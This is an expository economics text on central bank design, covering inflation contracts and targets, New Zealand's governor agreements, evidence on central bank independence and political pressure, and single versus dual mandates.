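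In the model, the banker gives way after large shocks to avoid being overridden, so the government never has to use its power. Overriding the banker has to be hard enough to protect the banker in ordinary years, but easy enough to be a real threat in a crisis. New Zealand's requirement that the government publish any override makes overriding politically harder, though nobody can set that difficulty as precisely as the model requires.

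### Charging the banker for inflation

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, and earlier work by Persson and Tabellini treat the problem as one of writing an employment contract. The banker shares society's preferences but also pays a penalty, t, for each percentage point of inflation. Economists call this an inflation contract. The banker now chooses π so that

(π − π*) + λ(π − πe − ε − k) + t = 0.

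The temptation to inflate enters this condition as −λk. If the government sets t equal to λk, the two cancel, and the banker behaves like someone who doesn't want to push output above its natural level. In the example, this penalty is 1 per point of inflation. The public then expects 2% inflation, the banker responds to shocks as the best rule requires, and the loss falls to 1.50.

The penalty can be this simple because, in the model, the temptation to inflate is equally strong whatever shock has hit the economy. Canzoneri and colleagues regard this as a quirk of the model. When they add politicians who press the central bank to keep interest rates low, the temptation varies with the shocks. A constant penalty then removes the inflation bias on average but leaves the bank reacting too strongly to shocks. If the political pressure distorts policy badly enough, even a fixed rule for money growth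 does better than the contract.

The contract also depends on the banker caring about output as much as society does. Walsh stresses that the penalty is meant to adjust the banker's objectives at the margin, not to replace them. A banker who cared only about inflation and faced the same penalty of 1 would hold inflation at 1% in all circumstances. The loss would be 2.25, more than if the government had kept control and used its discretion.

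The economist Lars Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found a way to get the same result without a financial penalty. The government gives the central bank an inflation target equal to the best rate minus the inflation bias, which is 1% in the example. This works because

½(π − 1)² = ½(π − 2)² + (π − 2) + ½.

A bank that dislikes departures from 1% inflation therefore acts like one that dislikes departures from 2% and also pays a penalty of 1 for each point of inflation. The first bank aims for 1%, but the temptation to raise output adds a point, so inflation averages 2%.

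| Arrangement | Average inflation | Rise in inflation after an oil shock of 1.5 | Fall in output after the same shock | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government with discretion | 3% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Inflation fixed at 2% | 2% | 0 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Conservative central banker | 2.32% | 0.21 | 1.29 | 1.64 |
| Penalty of 1 per point of inflation | 2% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Inflation target of 1% | 2% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

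Svensson's solution is odd in that the bank would overshoot its target by an average of one percentage point, year after year, and everyone would know it. Svensson accepted that such a target might not be fully credible but thought it much easier to implement than a contract. Canzoneri and colleagues doubted that a central bank could explain why its target was lower than the best rate of inflation, and noted that a large inflation bias might call for a target below zero. They inferred that no government had tried Svensson's approach, since there were no complaints about the level of actual targets.

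The target and the contract are no longer equivalent if the government is unsure how much the banker dislikes inflation. Schaling, Hoeberichts and Eijffinger (1998) find in *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty* that inflation then varies considerably more under the target. Suppose the public expects 2% inflation, there are no shocks, and the banker cares a fifth less about inflation than the government thought. Inflation is 2.15% under the target of 1% but stays at 2% under the contract, because the contract cancels the temptation to inflate directly, while the target relies on the banker's dislike of missing it. Schaling and colleagues conclude that a government in this position would do best to combine the contract with a conservative banker.

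Both designs also work less well when a slump in one year lowers output in the next, because the temptation to inflate then changes with the state of the economy. Svensson shows that in this case a constant target or a constant penalty removes the average inflation bias but not the part that varies with the economy.

### What New Zealand put in its contract

New Zealand came closest to putting the theory into practice. Before each term, the governor had to sign a written set of targets, the Policy Targets Agreement, which Walsh describes as an employment contract. The agreement defined the inflation target using the consumer price index and listed the events that could excuse a miss: changes in import and export prices, indirect taxes or government charges, a natural disaster, or a major loss of livestock to disease. These are all supply shocks, which the best rule would partly accommodate.

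According to the IMF's *Strategic Choices in Inflation Targeting*, the law also made the governor alone responsible for meeting the target, and a committee of the bank's non-executive directors monitored the governor's performance. The ground for dismissal was "inadequate performance", according to a 2002 speech from the Reserve Bank of New Zealand. While governor, Don Brash wrote of a "brave new world of contracted price stability" in *Reducing Inflation in New Zealand*.

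However, the contract did not tie the governor's pay to inflation. Canzoneri and colleagues report that its designers evidently considered penalties that would rise with inflation but chose the threat of dismissal instead. In 1996, the researchers knew of no country whose contract came closer to the theoretical one.

One reason is that nobody knows how large the penalty should be. The model measures money and the public's welfare on the same scale. A real governor may want to do the right thing, earn a place in history or get a good job afterwards, and a government can't observe how the governor weighs these against salary. A small penalty might be enough for one governor while another needs a large one, so a government can learn little about the second from its experience with the first. Inflation also responds to policy with a long delay, so the penalty for one governor's decisions may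 fall on the next. Canzoneri and colleagues suggest basing the penalty on expected inflation instead, as measured by long-term bond rates, because markets react at once.

The government could easily write a cruder version of the contract by fixing the governor's salary in dollars for several years. Each extra percentage point of inflation would then reduce the salary's real value by about 1%, so the penalty would be proportional to inflation. The government could weaken the penalty by indexing part of the salary to prices. New Zealand did something similar by setting the Reserve Bank's budget in dollars for five years at a time.

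Walsh showed that a government could, in theory, achieve the same result as a financial penalty by threatening to fire any governor who let inflation exceed a critical level. The threat is believable as long as there are suitable replacements, since the government then loses nothing by carrying it out. But Canzoneri and colleagues point out that the critical level has to change with the supply shock. Otherwise the government would fire governors for bad luck, and governors would protect themselves by responding too little to shocks.

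Countries without such contracts rely mainly on fear of embarrassment to keep central banks to their targets. A central bank that announces a target and misses it looks incompetent, and its officials may care about that more than about money. But people may criticise a bank for missing in either direction, so if the target is 2% and this year's shocks make 1% the best rate, this fear pushes the bank towards too much inflation. Publicity therefore works more like Rogoff's conservative banker than like Walsh's contract, because it distorts the bank's response to shocks.

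New Zealand's inflation averaged over 12% between 1973 and 1985, 6.9% between 1986 and 1992, and 1.35% between 1992 and 1994, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Accountability in Practice*. It is less clear whether the contract itself convinced people that inflation would fall. Surveys that Walsh cites show that the public's expectations fell only after inflation had fallen, and Svensson found in a test that the target lacked credibility until mid-1992, when the bank had already met it for more than six months. Michael Hutchison, however, found that the gap between the public's forecasts and the bank's narrowed after the Act. Inflation also fell faster than either the public or the bank had predicted, which could make the public look more sceptical than it was. The evidence suggests that the contract is more likely to have helped the bank earn trust than to have created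 trust when the governor signed it.

The first difficult test came in 1995, when the Reserve Bank forecast that consumer price inflation would exceed 3%, well above the permitted range of 0–2%. But the bank expected its own measure of "underlying" inflation to peak at 1.9%. Walsh took this as a sign that the bank could get around the Act's careful accountability by redefining inflation. Brash remained governor until 2002.

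Later agreements moved away from a single measure. The December 1999 agreement, reproduced in Scoop's *Policy Targets Agreement* (1999), required the bank to avoid unnecessary instability in output, interest rates and the exchange rate, and to explain any inflation outside the range. This is closer to the theory than it might seem, because an inflation penalty works well only if the banker also cares about output. According to Persson and Tabellini, since 2019 a committee has shared the responsibility that the governor used to bear alone.

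### Who enforces the contract?

In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, Bennett McCallum objected that contracts of this kind do not remove the time inconsistency but "merely relocate it". The government that has to enforce the contract is the same one that could not keep its promise of low inflation. Once the public has set wages expecting 2% inflation, the government would gain just as much by waiving the penalty as by breaking its own promise.

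A court could enforce the contract in a private dispute. Canzoneri and colleagues imagine the economist Allan Meltzer deciding that Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had violated his contract and that President Clinton was letting him get away with it. Meltzer would have no obvious higher authority to appeal to.

Jensen (1997) models the objection in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*. The government announces a penalty, the public forms its expectation, and the government may then change the penalty at a cost that rises with the square of the change. If scrapping a penalty of 1 would cost the government 0.5 in the example economy, its best choice is to announce a penalty of 1.15 and cut it to 0.69 once wages are set. The public anticipates the cut and correctly expects inflation of 2.31%. Delegation reduces the inflation bias by more than two-thirds, but only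 an infinite cost of changing the penalty would eliminate it.

Jensen also found that delegation can make it harder for a government to build a reputation. In the previous section, a government that set inflation itself would keep a promise of 2% if it gave next year's loss more than two-thirds as much weight as this year's. With the contract above, it has to give next year's loss more than 0.87 times as much weight. Breaking the promise now reduces the government's loss by only 0.13 instead of 0.33, because changing the penalty adds to its loss. But the punishment shrinks even more, because a public that no longer trusts the government expects inflation of 2.31% instead of 3%, which raises the government's loss by only 0.15.

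Most replies to McCallum and Jensen assume that laws are harder to change than interest rates. Persson and Tabellini argued in 1997, as quoted in Rotondi's *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (2000), that changing the institution only needs to be costly "within the time horizon of existing nominal contracts". If wages last a year and it takes a year to amend the central bank's law, the government cannot use an amendment to surprise anyone, because workers and firms can renegotiate by the time the law changes. This reply is strong when a legislature has to act, but weak when a minister can quietly reappoint a governor who missed the target.

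Some economists argue that delegation makes cheating visible, because the government could cheat only by changing the central bank's contract, and the public can observe such a change more easily than it can judge monetary policy. Jensen answers that this advantage comes from assuming the contract is transparent, not from delegation. Maurice Obstfeld and Rogoff add that a government could secretly compensate the banker for any penalty. Such a deal would be hard to detect if the reward were, say, a pleasant job a few years later.

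Rotondi adds the central banker's own reputation to Jensen's model. If the banker has announced an inflation target and wants a reputation for meeting it regardless of what the government does, the government gains less from changing the contract. The cost of changing it then has to be fairly high, but not infinite.

Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, attribute such costs to the separation of powers, which can slow a renegotiation, reduce the gains from it, or prevent it. Their example of credible delegation is the European Central Bank, which is protected by a treaty.

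McCallum's objection is therefore right about the contract itself, because a penalty adds no commitment if the government can waive it at will. The commitment comes from the time, votes and publicity needed to change the contract. But these obstacles protect a badly designed contract just as effectively, so a government that makes its arrangement hard to change also risks locking in the wrong incentives.

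### A contract for when interest rates can hit zero

The original contracts addressed only the temptation to create too much inflation. But a central bank may create too little if interest rates sometimes hit zero, as the previous section explained. Persson and Tabellini revised their contract in 2024 to deal with both problems. The ideal penalty per point of inflation becomes

λk + β(π* + r),

where r is the natural real interest rate in a slump and β is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the probability of hitting zero. Since r is a large negative number, the second term reduces the penalty. For the illustration given earlier, in which r is −3%, the formula gives a penalty equal to the inflation bias minus about 0.6.

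If the bias is smaller than that, the banker should receive a reward for each extra point of inflation. For example, a central bank that did not want to push output above its natural level would earn about 0.6 per point. This reverses the original contract, although the bank's dislike of inflation above 2% would still restrain it.

The contract applies only while interest rates are above zero, because in the model the bank cannot control inflation once rates reach zero. Anyone can check whether the rate is zero, but the bank sets it. Persson and Tabellini acknowledge that they have not worked out whether a bank might misrepresent the state of the economy to escape its penalty.

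The ideal penalty also changes with the natural level of output, which nobody can measure well enough to write into a contract. A more realistic version uses averages and adds a second penalty that rises with the square of any departure from a target:

T = T₀ + T₁π + ½T₂(π − πT)².

Here πT is the inflation target for normal times. T₁ is the penalty or reward for each point of inflation, so it can penalize misses on one side of the target more heavily than misses on the other. T₂ keeps inflation from drifting when the natural level of output, and therefore the bank's temptation to inflate, changes in ways the contract cannot account for. It also discourages the bank from letting inflation absorb supply shocks. T₂ should therefore be larger when the natural level of output is volatile and smaller when supply shocks are volatile.

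The model would justify a target of 3%, rather than the 2.5% in the earlier illustration, only if the chance of interest rates hitting zero exceeded 40% or the real rate in a slump were below −3.3%. Olivier Blanchard and Paul Krugman have proposed raising targets from 2% towards 4%, which is more than this model supports. Persson and Tabellini acknowledge that a wider range of demand shocks might raise their figure.

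Some central banks once had asymmetric targets. The European Central Bank at first aimed for inflation close to or below 2%, so it treated overshooting as the worse mistake. Since 2021 it has treated misses in either direction as equally undesirable. Persson and Tabellini estimate that a symmetric target is about right if the inflation bias is around 0.6 percentage points, and that a bank with a smaller bias should tolerate overshooting more than undershooting.

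When interest rates are at zero, central banks can still buy large quantities of bonds with new money, which economists call quantitative easing. Persson and Tabellini suppose that this raises the risk of a future financial crisis and that the bank only partly takes that risk into account. A bank that answers only for inflation and output will then buy too many bonds, and a target that ignores whether rates are at zero makes the problem worse. The most direct remedy is to make the bank answer for financial stability as well.

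Persson and Tabellini do not expect governments to start fining central bankers. They think that experts who set monetary policy care much more about their reputations than about material rewards. Their practical proposal is that elected politicians set an inflation target and the bank keeps inflation close to it on average over a fixed period, such as four years. The bank would explain any large miss in a single year, and outsiders would regularly review its performance.

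Walsh (2024), in *Comments on Persson and Tabellini's Designing Institutional Arrangements to Foster Nominal Stability*, questions how far the contract applies beyond a simple model. A more realistic model of the economy would require a more complicated contract, and a contract that is ideal in one model may do badly in another. Walsh also points out that the squared penalty makes the banker stabilise inflation too much, the same trade-off Rogoff described in 1985.

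It is also difficult to decide whose preferences the contract should reflect. The model takes society's best inflation rate and its weight on output as given, but Walsh cites a survey in which people's preferred inflation rate averaged 0.2%, far below the 2% most central banks target. Attitudes to inflation also vary with income, and economists' views have changed over time. Walsh suggests that the best practical arrangement may be a central bank with a goal set by others, a clear measure of its performance, and officials who care about both inflation and output. A government that followed this advice would still have to find such officials and depend on their character as well as their contract.

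## What the data say about independence and inflation

The theory of inflation bias predicts that a country that gives control of its interest rate to a central banker with the right incentives will have lower inflation than one that doesn't, and will lose no output on average. Economists have been testing this since the late 1980s, first by comparing countries and later by studying how individual countries fared after reforms, dismissals of central bankers, and phone calls between presidents and central bankers. Much of the research comes from central banks, which have a stake in the results.

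### Measuring independence

Most researchers start by measuring how independent a central bank is in law. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) introduced a legal index covering 72 countries over four decades. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) extended a newer index to 155 countries and a century of data. The newer index scores each central bank from 0 to 1 on 42 criteria, including who appoints the governor, who prevails in a dispute over policy, and whether the bank may lend to the government.

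What a government does can differ from what the law allows, so Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. They presumed that very frequent changes mean the government is removing governors who displease it. According to the Bundesbank's *Central bank independence*, an April 2026 speech surveying the evidence, more legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but made no visible difference in developing countries, where rapid turnover of governors went with higher inflation.

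The usual explanation is that practice departs further from the law in poorer countries. A governor whose legal term is seven years may last only two if the president can force a resignation. The statute is a reasonable guide to practice where governments generally obey it.

Governor turnover is also a flawed measure of independence. A governor who does whatever the finance minister wants may keep the job for decades and so look independent. High inflation can also force a governor out, in which case the inflation caused the turnover. SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence* adds that a government can leave the governor in place while it narrows the bank's mandate or makes resistance riskier. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) found that turnover often stopped predicting inflation once other differences between countries were taken into account. Where it still did, the result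 depended on including countries with very high inflation.

### The correlation and its critics

The best-known early result comes from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, who compared sixteen rich countries in 1993. The countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, and their growth was neither slower nor more volatile. The finding about volatility is surprising because in Rogoff's model, a conservative central banker lowers inflation but allows larger swings in output. Independent banks may also have avoided some swings that politicians would have caused, or something other than independence may have kept inflation low.

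Adam Posen argued in 1995 that opposition to inflation produces both central bank independence and low inflation. If a country's banks and savers hate inflation, they will lobby for an independent central bank and punish any government that lets prices rise, whoever sets the interest rate. Independence and low inflation will then appear together even if independence does nothing. Jacques Delors, the former president of the European Commission, once said that not all Germans believe in God, "but they all believe in the Bundesbank". Germany fits Posen's account as well as it fits the theory of delegation.

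In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron compared independence with other possible causes of inflation. They concluded that independence mattered relatively little, and that openness to trade and the government's need for revenue mattered more. A government that finds taxes hard to collect, for example, has more reason to print money.

A comparison of sixteen countries at one point in history cannot settle this dispute, because sixteen is too few to separate the effect of a statute from the effects of all the other differences between countries such as Germany and Spain.

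### Following countries through reforms

Later researchers instead compared each country with itself before and after it changed its central bank law. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, did this with Romelli's index for 134 countries between 1972 and 2023. In simplified form, their model is

πₜ = βIₜ₋₁ + γ₁πₜ₋₁ + γ₂πₜ₋₂ + γ₃πₜ₋₃ + γ₄πₜ₋₄ + other factors,

where I is the legal index and β is the effect of independence in the first year. The γ terms capture the tendency of inflation to persist, and they add up to about 0.65. A reform that lowers inflation this year therefore also lowers it next year, and the full effect is β/(1 − 0.65), or nearly three times the initial one.

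The estimates imply that when a rich country moves from 0.25 to 0.75 on the index, its inflation is about 1.3 percentage points lower in the first year and 3.7 points lower in the long run. For a developing country, the long-run reduction is about 10 points. Nearly all of the effect occurs within ten years, which could explain why earlier studies missed it in developing countries, where most reforms came after 2010.

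This method answers part of Posen's objection. A permanent German dislike of inflation cannot produce the result, because it was there both before and after any reform. But attitudes can change, and after a period of high inflation voters may demand both an independent central bank and smaller budget deficits. The estimated effect of independence would then include the effect of the smaller deficits.

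Athanasopoulos and colleagues try to address this problem by predicting each country's independence from its past level, the laws of neighbouring countries, and whether the country had recently been in an IMF lending programme. They find similar effects when they use only the predicted part of independence. The method works only if the predictors affect inflation solely through the central bank law. The IMF programmes are a doubtful choice because they usually come with budget cuts that would reduce inflation anyway.

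Other studies differ on where independence lowers inflation. The Bundesbank's survey cites one that found a significant effect in only a minority of more than 100 countries. Of two more recent papers, one found an effect only in developing economies and the other only in advanced ones. Legal reform probably lowers inflation on average, but these results are a poor basis for predicting its effect in a particular country.

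If independence restrains inflation by restraining the creation of money, the money supply should grow more slowly relative to output after a reform. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque found that it does in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, again with the full effect after about ten years. The effect was larger in countries that had never reversed an earlier reform, though these may also be the countries where the public most wanted low inflation.

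### When governments replace the governor

Changes of governor allow a more direct test of what happens when a government takes back control. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examined 132 such changes in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They judged from news reports that politics had motivated the old governor's exit or the new one's appointment in 50 cases, only five of them in advanced economies.

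They then compared countries after these changes with countries that had none, allowing for earlier trends. After a political change was announced, interest rates fell, inflation rose, and economic growth increased for a while, as the theory predicts when a government can still surprise the public. Over the longer run, the public seems to learn. In countries where most changes were political, forecasters expected inflation to exceed its target by about one percentage point even five years ahead. Where political changes were the norm, the gap was more than two points. The legal index showed no such pattern and was almost unrelated to how often governments interfered.

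The new governor's views also mattered. Bolhuis and colleagues call governors "unorthodox" if they favour unconventional tools and are willing to coordinate with the finance ministry. Long-term inflation expectations rose by about one point within two years when a political change brought in an unorthodox governor, but did not move when it brought in an orthodox one. However, the researchers classified governors using press coverage of their whole terms, so governors who went on to tolerate high inflation may have been more likely to be labelled unorthodox.

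Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who maintained that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the last, Naci Ağbal, two days after Ağbal raised the main interest rate to 19%. Ağbal's successor cut it to 14% by the end of 2021, although inflation was rising. Official inflation reached about 85% in October 2022. Euro area inflation peaked at 10.6% that same month, so the worldwide rise in energy prices can explain only a small part of Turkey's inflation.

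Turkey less clearly confirms the theory of inflation bias, in which the government knows that its policy will cause inflation but cannot resist it. Erdoğan publicly denied that his policy would cause inflation. Turkey therefore shows what can happen when nobody can stop a leader from acting on a mistaken view of the economy, which is a somewhat different argument for independence. After the 2023 election, Erdoğan changed his mind and appointed a governor who raised the interest rate from 8.5% to 45% within eight months, but the bank was no better protected from him than before.

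### Presidents and the Federal Reserve

The United States allows a different kind of test because political pressure on its central bank has varied far more than the law governing it. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, examined the daily schedules of every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials, including 160 for Richard Nixon and six for Bill Clinton.

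A president may meet with the Federal Reserve's chairman only to get advice in a recession, so Drechsel relies on one episode in which the motive to apply pressure seems clear. In late 1971 Nixon wanted low interest rates before the next year's election, and met or called the chairman, Arthur Burns, 34 times in six months. Burns's diary describes Nixon's demands. Burns also kept policy looser than many colleagues wanted. Before the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the rate-setting committee were for tighter policy, while afterwards most dissenters wanted looser policy.

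Drechsel uses a statistical model to find other periods that resemble late 1971. He defines political pressure as something that increases contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and he assumes it was the main reason contacts jumped in late 1971. He estimates that ten extra contacts in a quarter reduce the interest rate by about one percentage point and leave prices about 4% higher after several years. Half of Nixon's pressure, or 17 contacts over six months, would therefore raise prices by about 7% within a decade.

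The model assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so only the later increase is a finding. The estimates are also imprecise. Output does not clearly rise, which fits the theory that the public sees the pressure and expects inflation, but the plausible effects range widely in both directions.

Commenting on an earlier draft in *Discussion*, Handlan (2024) pointed out that the 1970s also had many other causes of inflation. Drechsel replies that a generic inflationary shock in 1971 raises prices only briefly in the same kind of model, and that adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure in the 1960s gives similar results to using Nixon's alone. Even so, doubling the estimate to match Nixon's full pressure gives a price rise of about 14%, in a decade when American prices doubled. Pressure on this scale is harmful, but those six months explain only a modest part of the great inflation.

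Counting private contacts also misses presidents who prefer to complain in public. The Federal Reserve chairs' calendars, which are less complete than the presidents' schedules, show only nine contacts with Donald Trump in his first term. *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2019) instead measured how the market's forecast of interest rates changed within minutes of each Trump tweet demanding looser policy. If investors had thought the central bank was immune to pressure, the forecast should not have moved.

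The expected interest rate fell by an average of 0.26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per tweet. Together, the tweets lowered expected rates by 10 basis points at short horizons and 27 at long ones. The total is several times larger when measured over a whole day, but other news can also move markets in that time. The short window gives good evidence that the tweets changed what investors expected. It gives much weaker evidence about whether they changed what the Federal Reserve did, and for that Bianchi and colleagues rely on a separate model of the months that followed.

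Comments by presidents other than Trump also move markets. Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Quantifying Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used three language models to sort Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025, keeping a classification when at least two models agreed. A president's call for lower rates reduced near-term rate expectations by about one basis point, and the effect was larger outside Trump's presidencies. Calls by Treasury secretaries and members of Congress had no detectable effect, and neither did calls for higher rates. Inflation expectations did not respond.

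Trump's attacks on the Federal Reserve since returning to office in 2025, including threats to remove its chair, have affected markets differently from his first-term tweets. According to the Bundesbank's account of new work by its economists Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, expected interest rates again fall when the pressure increases, but stock prices now fall too, whereas they rose after the tweets. The dollar weakens and gold becomes more expensive. Frankovic and Karau conclude that investors are worried about American institutions more generally. They find no rise in expected inflation, and if anything a slight decline.

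These results do not contradict Drechsel's, since investors may expect the Federal Reserve to resist. According to Axios' *Two words that worry global central bankers the most* (August 2026), efforts to undermine central banks around the world had so far achieved only modest success. The recent market data therefore show how investors react to an attempt to control the central bank, but not how much inflation would follow if the attempt succeeded.

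### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Independent central banks did not prevent the highest inflation in forty years. American inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022. The Federal Reserve had kept its interest rate near zero until March of that year, and the European Central Bank did not raise its own until July.

This is strong evidence against the idea that an independent central bank guarantees low inflation, but weaker evidence against the theory in the previous sections, which predicts lower inflation on average and allows a good central bank to let prices rise somewhat after a supply shock. There is also little sign that politicians forced the delay. Blinder observed that the Federal Reserve was facing supply shocks with an unreliable guide to how inflation behaves. Independence removes a reason to choose too much inflation, but it doesn't improve forecasts.

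Later events are more favourable to independence. Central banks raised rates quickly while some politicians objected, among them Sanna Marin, then Finland's prime minister, who shared a complaint that central banks were protecting their credibility "by driving economies into recession". By the middle of 2023 American inflation was down to about 3%, without a deep recession like the one that ended the inflation of the 1970s. One explanation is that people trusted central banks to restore low inflation and set wages and prices accordingly. But energy prices also fell and supply chains recovered, which would have lowered inflation under almost any central bank. Separating these explanations would require comparing countries that suffered similar shocks but whose central banks differed in independence.

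### Independence and public support

Posen's argument implies that a central bank law will achieve little in a country where nobody powerful wants low inflation. Some later evidence supports this. Jung and colleagues find that reforms restrain money growth most in democracies. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues argued in 2008 that reform does little where rulers can ignore the law or where strong institutions already restrain them, so it should matter most where constraints on rulers are moderate.

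Governments can also comply with a reform and then work around it. Vasso Ioannidou and colleagues found that governor appointments became more political as legal independence increased, which weakened the link between the law and inflation. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* cites research by Carola Binder, which found that about a tenth of 118 central banks faced political pressure in an average year in the 2010s, including some with strong legal protection.

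Otmar Issing, who later became the European Central Bank's first chief economist, wrote in 1993 that independence was necessary for price stability but not sufficient. His claim that it is not sufficient is hard to dispute after Turkey, where the central bank's legal duty to keep prices stable did not protect its governors. He probably went too far in calling it necessary, since Japan had low inflation for most of the 1980s, when its finance ministry could still give the central bank orders.

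However, public support cannot be the whole explanation. American voters' views on inflation did not change each time Nixon pressured Burns, and inflation is higher after a government replaces a central bank governor for political reasons, even after accounting for the country's earlier trends. The evidence therefore supports protecting central bankers in practice more strongly than it supports any particular statute. A law can help by making interference slow and visible, but only if someone is prepared to object when the government interferes anyway.

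## Narrow and broad mandates

Independence protects every choice that the law leaves to the central bank, so the mandate determines how many political decisions a government delegates along with control of the interest rate. In the example economy from earlier sections, the best response to an oil shock of 1.5 depends on λ, the weight society places on output. If λ is 0.5, inflation should rise by 0.5 points and output should fall by 1. If λ is 2, inflation should rise by 1 point and output should fall by 0.5. A worker who might lose a job and a pensioner living on savings will probably prefer different values of λ, and economic theory cannot settle which is right. A law that lists several goals without weighting them leaves that political decision to the central bank.

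### Four mandates compared

Congress gave the Federal Reserve its present goals in 1977. The Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* directs it to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", without setting numerical targets or assigning weights to the goals. People call this the dual mandate because the third goal tends to follow from the other two. Congress had considered a more specific mandate. According to the Richmond Fed (2011), Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted explicit employment goals, government jobs to make up any shortfall, and a larger role for the president in monetary policy.

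The central bank has filled the gaps itself. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) sets an inflation goal of 2% but no figure for employment, on the grounds that the maximum level of employment "is not directly measurable". When the two goals conflict, the rate-setting committee promises a "balanced approach" that considers how far inflation and employment are from where they should be and how long each will take to return. The statement describes how the committee will think about λ but does not commit it to a value.

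The European Central Bank must put price stability ahead of its second goal, supporting the Union's general economic policies. Van 't Klooster points out that the Union's objectives include "cultural and linguistic diversity" and the sustainable development of the Earth, so the second goal could in theory cover almost anything. Even with this ranking, the bank can weigh output against inflation. It aims for 2% inflation over the "medium term", which has no fixed length, so it can protect output by taking longer to reach the target.

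The Bank of England has the same order of goals, but the Treasury's annual remit sets a numerical target for the first, which has been 2% since 2003. Persson and Tabellini note that the Treasury regularly mentions other goals and economic shocks in the remit, but never changed the target during the long periods when interest rates were close to zero. Since 2013 the Treasury has also used the remit to ask the Bank's committee to explain how it is trading off inflation against the stability of output. The committee therefore largely chooses how quickly to return inflation to the target the Chancellor has set.

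In 2018 a Labour-led government in New Zealand added "maximum sustainable employment" to the Reserve Bank's single goal of price stability. In 2021, after low interest rates had helped push up house prices, the finance minister also required the bank to consider the effect of its decisions on the government's housing policy. A National-led government removed the employment goal in December 2023.

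| Central bank | Goals | Ranking | Who sets the inflation target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Maximum employment, stable prices, moderate long-term interest rates | None | The bank |
| European Central Bank | Price stability, support for the Union's economic policies | Price stability first | The bank |
| Bank of England | Price stability, support for the government's economic policy | Price stability first | The Treasury |
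| Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2018–2023 | Price stability, maximum sustainable employment | None | The finance minister |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand, since December 2023 | Price stability | Single goal | The finance minister |

### The case for a single goal

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out a general argument against giving an agent several tasks when some are easier to measure than others. In their example, teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity or creative thinking, which no test measures well.

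A simplified version of their model shows how strong the effect can be. An agent puts effort e₁ into a task that the principal can measure and e₂ into one that it can't. The agent cares about both tasks to the same degree, b, and also receives a reward, a, for each unit of effort on the first. Effort costs the agent ½(e₁² + e₂²) + ce₁e₂, where c lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the tasks compete more for the agent's time. The agent then chooses

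e₁ = [a + (1 − c)b] / (1 − c²)

e₂ = [(1 − c)b − ca] / (1 − c²).

Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.5. With no reward, the agent puts an effort of 0.67 into each task. A reward of 0.5 doubles effort on the first task and halves it on the second, and a reward of 1 makes the agent abandon the second task. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a principal may do better to weaken the reward for the measurable task, or to give the two tasks to different people.

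The tendency to neglect less visible work is a serious problem for a central bank that sets interest rates and also supervises commercial banks. Inflation figures come out every month, while outsiders may learn that supervision was poor only when a bank fails. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, cites Holmström and Milgrom's work on this point and gives the Federal Reserve under Alan Greenspan as an example of an institution that concentrated on its most visible mission.

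The argument is weaker against a mandate that combines inflation with employment, because the same committee affects both with the same decision, so attention to one takes little away from the other. The better objection is that such a mandate makes the bank harder to judge. In the example economy, any rise in inflation between 0 and 1.5 points after the oil shock is the best response for some value of λ. If the law does not specify λ, officials can defend almost any result by saying they were protecting the other goal. Ruth Richardson, a former finance minister of New Zealand, prefers a single mandate because it gives "a clear yardstick: did inflation stay near target or not?" (quoted in Farrar, 2026, *Ruth calls it straight*).

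Tucker wants legislatures to give each independent agency a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. An agency should receive more than one mission only under four conditions:

1. The missions are closely intertwined.
2. Combining them in one agency should produce better results than separating them.
3. Each mission has its own committee, established by law, and most of its members sit on no other committee.
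4. The chair and some other members sit on several committees, so that information passes between them.

The third condition applies Holmström and Milgrom's advice to separate the jobs, and the fourth limits the drawbacks of separating them. The Bank of England works roughly this way. One committee sets interest rates, another handles financial stability, and the Governor chairs both.

### Would a different mandate change interest rates?

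Whether a central bank's mandate covers only inflation or also employment may matter less in practice than either side expects. In an ordinary recession, unemployment is too high and inflation is too low, so lowering interest rates serves both goals. A central bank with only an inflation goal will also watch employment, because a tight labour market often pushes up wages and then prices. The goals conflict mainly after a supply shock, when inflation and unemployment rise together.

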